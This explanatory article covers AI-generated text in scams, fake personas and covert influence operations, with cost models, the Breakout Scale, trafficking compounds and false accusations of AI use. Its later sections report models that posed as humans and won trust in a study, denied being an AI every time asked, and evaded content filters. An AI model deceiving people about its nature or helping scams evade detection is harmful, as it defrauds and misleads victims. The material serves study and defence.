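# AI-Generated Text in Scams, Fake Personas and Covert Propaganda, and the Suspicion It Casts on Honest Writers

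## What is being generated, and what counts as deception

AI-generated text is writing produced by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. People use these programs for cover letters, translations, homework and scientific papers, generally for ordinary reasons. Fraudsters, covert propagandists and people who run fake identities use them too, and the text they generate has much the same style as other users' text. Readers who learn to distrust that style end up distrusting some honest writers as well.

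A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or fragment, then adds one of the likelier ones. The probabilities come from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which developers run an enormous collection of writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers to correct its prediction errors. This process itself doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and it generates sincere and fake apologies in the same way.

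The recognisable manner comes largely from a later stage, called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers at this stage reward outputs that match human preferences and penalise those that do not. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second program (a reward model) to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Raters tend to give higher scores to tidy, clearly organised prose, according to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), so the training selects for it.

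A language model's stylistic habits can come from very small human preferences. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people and showed them pairs of scientific abstracts, matched for length and as far as possible for content. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that a Meta model used especially often after training on human preferences. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. No single rater would notice a preference this small, but Juzek and Ward argue that training at scale entrenches it. They could not test AI companies' own raters, whose data is mostly secret, so they recruited participants from the kinds of countries where companies often hire raters.

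So a model's default style reflects what raters liked, and readers can learn very little from it about the person who typed the prompt. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) traced one irritating habit of recent models to the same sort of preference data in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They stated in a footnote that they had used AI to help write some sections of the paper.

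### Three separate facts about a text

People who are suspicious of AI text usually conflate three possibilities: that a language model wrote the text, that what it states is false, and that someone has disguised its source. Any of these can be true without the others.

Whether AI wrote a text, whether its source is misrepresented, and whether its claims are false are separate questions. If a tenant writes to her landlord about a real leak, has a chatbot smooth the grammar, and signs the letter, AI wrote some of the sentences, but the letter is truthful about both the leak and who sent it. If a website publishes an accurate article on trade policy under the name of a professor who does not exist, it misleads readers about whose judgement they are relying on, even if a person wrote every word. If a man makes up a story about a local politician and posts it under his own name, the story is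 false, although he used no AI and hid no source. A generated scam message, such as a note from "your bank" about a frozen account, is written by AI, misrepresents its source, and makes a false claim.

Deception here means deliberately giving readers a false belief, either about the subject or about who is addressing them and why. The tenant does neither. A student who submits a generated essay where the rules require unaided work is a harder case. The essay may be accurate throughout, but by putting their name on it, the student makes a false claim about its source. The AI use is deceptive because of the rule, and the same paragraphs in an office memo would not deceive anyone.

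A covert campaign can use AI and still mislead readers with copied text. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked, all linked to experts on the institute's website, were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were credited to the wrong people, including a study of migration governance credited to a food scientist. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. A reader who checked the articles for AI-generated text would mostly have found other people's published work, and might well have been reassured that the site was trustworthy.

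The falsehood of a text is also weak evidence that AI wrote it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure leaves out generated text that nobody recognised, so the real share is probably higher, but even if it were many times higher, people would still have produced most of the flagged material.

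Some people also use AI openly in political content. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. Indian creators of political content often made their use of AI obvious because this lowered their legal and reputational risks, and because they wanted to persuade people more than to fool them. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan saw outright deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain views appeared to be online. Such distortion doesn't require false statements. If one office runs five hundred accounts and each posts a defensible opinion, readers are misled about how many people hold it.

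### What the operators want from the reader

A scammer wants money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (a strong emotion, such as attraction or alarm) and a "sting" (the payment). The stages can take minutes or months. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds emotional trust over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fraudulent investment. Other groups target people who have already lost money, posing as law firms that can recover it for a fee.

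Some messages that look like scams have other aims. OpenAI found accounts, probably in China, drafting emails in which a consulting firm offered American officials and policy analysts well-paid but vaguely described advisory work. The company thought a foreign intelligence service might be trying to recruit them, though it could not establish that anyone had sent the emails.

A fake persona is an invented person, with a name, a history and accounts, through whom someone else speaks. Its maker wants trust that a stranger would not otherwise get. The persona may be a lover or a lawyer in a scam, or an independent expert in propaganda. Operators also publish fake articles to exploit the trust readers place in the press. If they are careless, the published text may contain a prompt leak, which is a piece of the instructions given to the model or of its reply to them.

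Covert propagandists' motives are harder to identify, since many seem not to care whether they convert anybody. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce new research from Clemson University and say that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the researcher Josh Goldstein adds that a state sometimes wants people to give up on a topic. For some operations, the real audience may be the client. OpenAI judged that one network, which posted about a criminal case in Argentina, seemed built to give the appearance of online engagement without achieving much of it.

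### Covert influence operations and the Breakout Scale

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also counts efforts that are only partly covert. An operation need not use AI, and its message may be true or sincerely held by many people. For example, operators linked to China drew on existing worries about energy prices when they joined the American argument over data centres. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. A resident who objected to a data centre for the same reason, under her own name, was taking part in local politics.

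Narrative laundering hides the source of a planted story by passing it through seemingly independent outlets. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* describes a typical case, in which a Nigerian news site and others in Africa carried a fabricated report that Ukraine's first lady had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The story then spread on social media with a newspaper's name attached. The method long predates language models. In 1983 the KGB planted a story in a Soviet-funded New Delhi paper that the United States had manufactured HIV. The claim eventually reached the *CBS Evening News*, although the presenter told viewers that the source offered no hard evidence (Poynter, 2023).

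Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to compare how far such efforts spread. Ben Nimmo, who has researched influence operations since 2014, proposed it in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Washington think tank Brookings. He expanded on it in a handbook from Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Investigators count the platforms that carry an operation's content and the communities that see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper. The examples below are Nimmo's.

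| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost one another, while no other user reposts them |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, typically to no response |
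| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in four countries began to share its posts in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article about Starbucks that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
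| Six | It causes action in the real world or in policy, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

A news outlet can raise an operation to Category Four without endorsing its claims, because its report exposes new people to them. Nimmo ranks celebrities above the press because a candidate who repeats a story prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star brings it to people who may not follow the news.

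The scale measures only potential impact, because an operation can reach many people without influencing them. An operation's category can also jump from one week to the next. Secondary Infektion stayed at Category Two for almost its whole life, then reached Five with a single leak. Operations that used AI have mostly scored low. None of those in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, rose above Category Two, according to The Decoder. Two operations in the February 2026 report reached the low end of Category Four after news sites in Argentina and several African countries published their articles. Even in those cases, OpenAI did not consider AI-written content the decisive factor in engagement, and gave more weight to the popularity of the posting accounts.

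The scale is poorly suited to operations that aim at relationships within online communities. In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described one such operation, a business that ran fake political personas for paying clients. *Towards A New Toolkit* discusses the case and argues that wide exposure is the wrong way to measure it. That seems right, because a persona that patiently befriends the forty members of a local group would score a One but might matter more than a forged document on three hundred websites.

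### Two kinds of error

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Anyone trying to identify generated text from the text alone has to rely on stylistic markers, which are words, punctuation marks (such as the em dash) or sentence patterns that are more common in generated text than in human text. Deceivers know about these markers. OpenAI found published propaganda from which someone had removed the em dashes, in one case leaving the sentences garbled. An honest person who has used a chatbot to tidy a letter has less reason to remove them.

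The reliability of an accusation that a text is AI-generated depends on the false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a reader or detector wrongly calls AI-generated. The base rate is the share of all the texts being judged that are AI-generated. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 2% catches every generated text, and it checks 1,000 letters, of which 50 are generated. It flags those 50 and 19 of the 950 human-written ones, so more than a quarter of its accusations are wrong. If only five of the letters are generated, the same detector flags about 25, of which about 20 were written by people.

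Readers can easily overlook a second base rate, the share of texts that are deceptive. If most people who send model-written messages are honest, a reader may correctly recognize that a model wrote a message and still be wrong to conclude that the sender is a fraud.

This leads to two harms. Some people believe the deceptive text, and lose money or form opinions by trusting someone who does not exist. Others write honestly, with or without AI, but a reader or a detector wrongly identifies them as deceivers. Investigators saw the second danger even before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022, Jackson and colleagues warned that if researchers wrongly label genuine posts as part of an influence operation, platforms may censor real people for expressing their own opinions.

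## How cheaper text changes the costs of deception

AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, with separate prices for input tokens (the prompt and any earlier conversation) and output tokens (the new text). *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model in 2023, cost 60 dollars per million output tokens. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each sold a small model for 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A social media post is about 40 tokens long, so the output for ten million posts cost about 24,000 dollars with GPT-4 in 2023. The same output costs about 200 dollars with one of these small models and about 16,000 dollars with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's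 *Pricing* lists at 40 dollars per million output tokens.

Competition has driven much of the recent fall in prices. OpenAI cut the price of an earlier small model by about 80% in July 2026 under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Prices sometimes rise, though, and Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. Willison also warns that the price per token can mislead, because some models generate a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer.

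A short message now costs almost nothing to generate. How much this helps a deceiver depends on how much of their budget they used to spend on writing.

### Propaganda: checking drafts against writing posts

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, compare two ways of producing *n* propaganda posts. Either employees write every post, or a language model generates drafts and employees check them, throw away the bad ones and publish the rest. The comparison needs five quantities:

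- *w*, the hourly wage
- *Lₕ*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- *Lᵣ*, the number of drafts a person can check in an hour
- *c*, the cost of generating one draft
- *p*, the share of drafts that are usable

Human writing costs *n* × *w*/*Lₕ*. With a model, the operator needs 1/*p* drafts for each usable post and pays to generate and check every one of them, so the cost is (*n*/*p*) × (*c* + *w*/*Lᵣ*). If generating a draft costs next to nothing, the model is cheaper whenever

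*Lᵣ*/*Lₕ* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, for example, the model saves money as long as a person can check more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

Musser, one of the co-authors, developed this into a fuller analysis with slightly different notation. There *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster the same person can check drafts, and *IC* is the cost of running the model for one draft. The model is worth using when

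(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*)/*p* < *w*/*L*.

Generating posts saves money only if the cost of generating and checking a draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable, is below the cost of writing a post by hand. In a hypothetical operation, writing a post costs 2 dollars, checking a draft costs 40 cents and generating one costs 1 cent, so each draft costs 41 cents whether or not it is usable.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost of each usable post |
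|---|---|
| 10% | 4.10 dollars |
| 20.5% | 2.00 dollars (break-even) |
| 50% | 82 cents |
| 75% | 55 cents |
| 100% | 41 cents |

If half the drafts are usable, making generation free lowers the cost of a usable post only from 82 cents to 80. Doubling the checker's speed instead lowers it to 42 cents. An operator who has people check every draft therefore has little to gain from further cuts in token prices, and much more from better drafts or faster checking.

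Musser estimated real values for the models and prices of 2023. The wages came from press reports on Russian propaganda outfits, which paid 1.41 to 9.53 dollars an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts in that time. On these figures, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Nobody had measured how fast propagandists check drafts, so Musser took a range from studies of programmers using AI suggestions and assumed that checking was 2 to 10 times faster than writing. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, using a language model broke even on average when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about 3 million dollars, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. The interval on that saving is wide, from 430,000 dollars to 9.4 million.

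The fall in token prices since 2023 has hardly changed the break-even point. Even if generation were free, the condition would be *p* > 1/α, and the average of 1/α over Musser's range is about 20%, compared with 25% at 2023 prices. The share of usable drafts has probably changed more. Goldstein and colleagues were writing about models that repeated themselves and lost coherence in long texts. Even then, Musser notes, 16 of 18 propaganda articles that researchers generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, were relevant to the intended thesis. Relevance is a low bar, but it would be surprising if fewer than 75% of a current model's short posts were usable, unless it refused the request.

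An operator could also skip the checking. On Musser's 2023 figures, the cost of a post would then drop from 44 cents to about 1 cent, and a set-up cost of 10,000 dollars would be recovered after some 23,000 posts. Musser still expected most operators to keep a human in the process, except where they only wanted to distract people and cared little about individual posts. Unchecked posts can expose the operation. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which any human checker would have caught.

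The savings are modest for most operations. If each post costs 30 cents less, a campaign of 100,000 posts saves $30,000, which matters to a small firm but hardly to a state. In the data Twitter released on campaigns between 2018 and 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded ten million posts, although Musser thinks these counts are serious underestimates.

AI companies can raise the cost of propaganda again by monitoring their users and banning propagandists. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative were human writing, and 75% of the model's drafts were usable, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make human writing the cheaper option. But an operator can also switch to an open model. If 70% of that model's drafts were usable, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post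 campaign before the operator would switch.

The closer open models are to monitored ones in capability, the less a propagandist loses by switching to avoid monitoring, and by late 2026 the gap was small. In October the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release it for download within weeks. An independent index scored it at 55, behind only a Claude model at 58, according to Willison. A difference that small can hardly matter for a forty-token post.

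Musser's calculation also leaves out quality. Investigators have often caught operations because the operators saved effort on writing. Goldstein and colleagues describe the Inside Syria Media Center, a website that Russian military intelligence ran with invented journalists. Articles under one invented name were plagiarised from articles under another, and an editor who asked about a submission got an odd reply and began to investigate. A later Russian operation hired real freelance writers, some of whom looked into the outlets they were writing for and helped expose them. A language model can produce a new article in seconds, so an operator no longer needs to plagiarise or hire freelancers. Some operators have used this speed to publish more, including those of DC Weekly, a fake American news site whose output grew after they adopted a language model. Others still copy, as the people behind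 the International Burke Institute did.

### Scams: the cost of answering replies

Sending an email was almost free long before language models, but in many scams, once someone replied, the scammer had to spend hours or weeks persuading them to pay. Cormac Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) uses this difference to explain a puzzle about advance-fee fraud, in which the scammer promises a fortune and asks for fees to release it. On one website that collected such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Nigeria was already widely associated with this kind of fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible should have named almost anywhere else.

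In Herley's model a scammer faces *N* people, of whom a fraction *d* are viable, meaning that they would really end up paying. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain *G*, and pursuing anyone else loses *C*. The scammer can't tell for certain who is who, and so pursues a share *tₚ* of the viable people (the true positives) and a share *fₚ* of the rest (the false positives). The expected profit is

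*E*{*R*} = (*d* × *tₚ* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fₚ* × *C*) × *N*.

The first term is the money from people who pay, and the second is the effort wasted on people who don't. If a scammer pursues everybody, both shares equal 1, and the scam is profitable only if *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). Suppose a victim is worth 1,000 dollars. If a failed conversation costs 20 dollars, more than one person in 51 must be viable. If it costs 10 cents, about one in 10,000 is enough.

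Herley thought that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the Nigerian story. When victims are that rare, a scammer has to avoid false positives, the people who reply with interest and take up hours of correspondence, but then consult a relative or a search engine and never pay. An absurd email puts most of them off before they reply. It also loses some people who would have paid, but the scammer still makes more money overall.

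A hypothetical scammer can send a million people either a far-fetched email or a plausible one. The scammer answers every reply and gains 1,000 dollars from each person who pays.

| | Far-fetched email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Result if each failed conversation costs 20 dollars | 8,200 dollars profit | 19,600 dollars loss |
| Result if each failed conversation costs 10 cents | 9,991 dollars profit | 19,802 dollars profit |

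The plausible email becomes the better choice once a failed conversation costs less than about $5.30. A conversation conducted by a language model can already cost less than that. Suppose the model has 1,000 tokens of instructions and sends 100 replies of 60 tokens each, answering messages of 40 tokens. It has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, so input tokens account for nearly all the cost. The conversation costs about 6 cents with the cheapest models and about $5 with Claude Fable 5.2, before Anthropic's discounts for repeated text.

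Researchers who used language models against scammers found similarly low costs. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that posed as victims to keep scammers talking. It engaged more than 500 scammer accounts, and its language models cost about 2 dollars a day at peak use. A scammer would need much the same kind of messages.

When replies cost less, scammers can also profitably pursue less promising people. Herley works through a case in which 1% of people are viable targets, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who is viable. The most profitable plan is to pursue 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. If the cost of failure falls to an eleventh and nothing else changes, those shares rise to 81.8% and 18.2%. In a population of a million, the number of victims rises from 3,400 to 8,180, while the number of people pursued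 who lose nothing rises from about 13,000 to about 180,000. Most of the additional deceptive messages therefore go to people who will not fall for them but may well become warier of strangers.

Cheaper attempts also help beginners. Herley considers a scammer with 10,000 dollars who spends 20 dollars on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. That scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 10 cents an attempt, the same budget covers 100,000 attempts, which should yield about a hundred victims.

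Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* drew the same conclusion from Herley's argument: the labour of persuading people who reply had limited scams, and language models were about to remove that limit. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar expects more sophisticated cons against people who used to think they were too clever to fall for the Nigerian prince scam. Both arguments are predictions based on costs. The estimates for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, support these predictions but are also calculations. Researchers estimated that AI-written phishing would break even at about 5,000 targets once development costs were included, Frank on Fraud (2025) reports. For groups of around 10,000, they estimated up to 50 times the profit of traditional methods, according to The Debrief.

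A scam conversation that costs little to generate can still fail to get the victim's money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines whether commercial models can do the work of a scam in which a fake seller on an online marketplace asks the buyer to pay a delivery fee. It scores each conversation by what happened to the victim's money, because a model may refuse, or may seem to follow its instructions throughout and still not get the money. Like the propagandist's unusable drafts, these failures would cancel the scammer's savings if they happened often enough.

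Cheaper text also weakens Herley's proposal to plant fake victims who waste scammers' effort, as hobbyists known as scam-baiters already did by hand. A thousand fake victims would cost a scammer 20,000 dollars at the old price per conversation in the example above, and 100 dollars at the new price. They could still hinder the scammer if they kept the conversation going long enough to take up a human accomplice's time.

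### Bad English as a warning sign

For years, people learned to treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, which was reasonable for two reasons. First, many scammers and propagandists worked in a second language and could not easily do better. Musser notes that stilted phrasing and idioms translated word for word often helped investigators identify foreign influence operations. Second, scammers who could have written a more convincing message had a reason to put off sceptical readers. Herley makes this argument about far-fetched stories. People often extend it to spelling mistakes, but the evidence for that is thinner.

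Language models weaken both reasons. A scammer with poor English can get a fluent message for a fraction of a cent, and a scammer with good English no longer needs to drive away doubtful prospects so early. A later stage may still require human labor, such as a phone call from an accomplice, but the scammer can pick out the most likely victims during the automated conversation beforehand.

Once scammers use language models, the old rule of distrusting messages with mistakes can do harm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 unexpected messages, 100 are scams, and 60 of those contain obvious mistakes. So do 90 of the 900 honest messages, many of them from people writing in a second language. A message with mistakes therefore has a 40% chance of being a scam. If the scammers start using language models and only five of their messages still contain mistakes, while the honest writers write as before,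 that chance falls to about 5%. A message in correct English is then about twice as likely to be a scam as one with mistakes. A reader who keeps to the old rule will mostly suspect honest people with imperfect English and will trust nearly all of the scams.

Correct English is no proof of fraud either. In the same example, about nine in ten of the correctly written messages are honest.

### What cheap text does not supply

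Text is one of several things a deceiver needs. Goldstein and colleagues list four requirements for a propaganda campaign that uses AI: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience whose beliefs the message can affect. Cheap models meet the first two. Distribution requires accounts that platforms don't remove and that real people follow, and Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of these accounts often costs more than producing the content.

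Adding that expense to the earlier hypothetical makes the percentage saving much smaller. Suppose that accounts and distribution cost 3 dollars a post, on top of the 2 dollars for writing. When the model cuts the cost of writing to 82 cents, the total falls from 5 dollars to 3.82, a saving of 24%, compared with 59% for the text alone. The posts are still useless to the operator if nobody reads them, and few AI-assisted operations so far have spread far beyond their own accounts.

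Propagandists also don't always look for the cheapest method. Musser suggests that a government department whose budget depends on its headcount may have little reason to automate, while private firms that sell propaganda have a strong one. Governments paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. Convenience may matter more than price or capability. Analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes (fabricated images and video) in the 2010s, but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years. AI images became common only when easy-to-use tools appeared.

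Scammers similarly depend on payment channels. In Herley's model, a target is not viable if the scammer can't collect their money, even if the messages fooled them completely. A criminal who steals a bank password but can't make an irreversible transfer has failed. Emptying accounts usually requires money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on, and Herley points out that someone has to recruit and manage them. A language model can help write the recruitment messages, but the mules still want their share and banks can still block the transfer. Herley (2016) emphasises in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals must also expect an overall profit. An attack that is technically possible may therefore never be worth carrying out.

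Competition also limits the gains, because every scammer can buy the same cheap text. As more scammers pursue the same people, some potential victims will already have lost their savings and others will have learned to be careful, so the share of viable victims falls. In Herley's terms, a lower *d* offsets part of the benefit of a lower *C*. However, a scammer who pays 10 cents for a failed conversation can tolerate a far lower *d* than one who pays 20 dollars.

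A model can generate the messages that build a victim's trust, but the victim may need weeks of them before sending money, and cheaper text does not shorten that time. It does let one operator keep many more conversations going at once, if the model costs less than the people who would otherwise type the messages. But some scam operations use trafficked workers whose labour is cheaper than AI.

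## Scams run through text conversation

Romance-baiting consists mostly of typing, and trafficking victims in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia do much of it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how these workers use AI. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample is not random, but few other people could describe the work from the inside.

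### Who does the work at each stage

The scam begins when low-level workers message strangers. They pretend to have texted a wrong number, or write from dating and social media profiles that they often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100. One trafficked worker had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. As in Herley's model, dropping unpromising people early is worthwhile because the next stage takes so much labour.

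In that stage, the same low-level workers build trust. They write to the target every day for weeks or months, following playbooks and working under quotas that managers enforce with threats or violence. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a field most men would not ask much about. The worker gradually brings up investing, presenting it as something the persona happens to be good at.

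Once the target trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who extracts the money by steering the victim to a fake investment platform that displays invented profits. One worker had heard that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200. Early on, victims can often withdraw real money. When they later try to withdraw larger sums, the scammers demand fees or claim that the account is frozen, and continue until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

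In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, and the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87% as the share of scam labour that a language model could take over. The figure comes from a single division, though every insider described the same split between junior and senior work.

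From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on pasted chat histories. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Some compounds were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several victims at once, but nobody described a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage.

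Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the token. That may have changed since. At late-2026 prices, sending a victim 40 replies a day, with 3,000 tokens of instructions and recent conversation processed before each one, costs a little over 1 cent a day with the cheapest models and about a dollar with Claude Fable 5.2. Replacing a worker who keeps 30 conversations going would therefore cost a compound about 40 cents or $30 a day, plus the cost of building the system. Trafficked labour could well still be cheaper than the best models, but that is doubtful for the cheapest ones, provided they can keep up a persona for weeks.

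The senior specialists' jobs look safer. Insiders consistently described extraction as too important to delegate to software, since one mistake can waste weeks of work.

### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues ran a blinded trial to test whether a model could build trust without a human operator. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and that it involved chatting on WhatsApp with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the lead author's university who had six hours of training based on scam playbooks. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chatbots normally reply at once, in polished paragraphs, and only when someone writes to them, so the researchers added software that made the program's messages look like casual texting, kept track of earlier days' chats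 and sometimes restarted a lapsed conversation.

Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished. In questionnaires at the end, they gave the AI partner higher trust scores than the human one (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a thousand). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, but for reliability it was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also sent the AI partner 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

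On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). This is weaker evidence than the trust scores. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have wanted the productivity tool more. The paper gives no p-value, but an exact test would give one between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many of the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

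The human partners were also beginners. Real scammers have months of practice and may face punishment if they fail, and the researchers expect them to do better. Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have enjoyed this sort of conversation more than most people would. They had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The trial does show that models from early 2025 could pass as a person for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained amateur.

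Some participants had doubts. One wondered whether a partner was an AI because of "how nice and caring his answers are", but asked and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. The question was also much easier by then, because participants knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. The doubter's reasoning would also cast suspicion on honest people, since a real friend may be nice and caring too.

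### Why content filters missed the conversations

AI companies offer developers content filters that check text for harmful material. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they could not send victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had a model generate 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

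The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and the other two flagged 2% or less. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that all of them were false alarms, so the filters had correctly detected none of the scams. In one case, the filter had classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

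The filters judged each message separately, and a kind question about somebody's day is harmless when read alone, because the deception lies in who is asking and what they plan to do a month later. Llama Guard was better at catching scams with more obvious wording. It flagged 97.6% of generated tax scams, which were short and threatening, and 75.6% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. The OpenAI and Google filters missed both kinds, because their makers designed them mainly to find abusive language.

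The test was hard because the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. In a real scam, the specialist makes that request, possibly without using the AI company's model. A filter strict enough to flag the earlier messages would probably also flag many real courtships.

Asking the other party whether they are an AI did not help either. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions for the human persona, then asked each one five such questions, 20 times each. All three models denied being an AI every time.

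### Fake dating agencies, task scams and fake lawyers

AI companies can also look at what an account does over time, which is how OpenAI found several scam networks. Some operators made detection easier. Users in one network, probably based in Cambodia, gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

That network ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, and it had automated more of the work than the compounds that Gressel and colleagues describe. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the network paid for social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. Human operators and automated replies then continued the conversation on the messaging app Telegram. Finally, a human "mentor" who used ChatGPT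 to write and translate pressed the man to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit.

The missions came from an older fraud, the task scam, in which scammers promise high pay for trivial online work and then ask workers for money before they can collect any earnings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one that offered more than $5 for a TikTok like, though some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. One of the scam's text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They do not seem to have used it to write their routine introductory messages, perhaps because the same text suited every target.

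Another network offered to recover money lost to fraud, and used ChatGPT to invent at least six law firms. It also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where many American victims report online fraud. The supposed lawyers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would release it. ChatGPT produced fake bar association cards, as well as confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help. Here too, the most common use was translation, often with a request for American English or a lawyer's style.

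In cases like these, the victim is often reading a fluent translation of a human scammer's own message. Checking whether the law firm has a licence and a real address is therefore more useful than studying its English. OpenAI's investigators used such checks to identify the fake firms.

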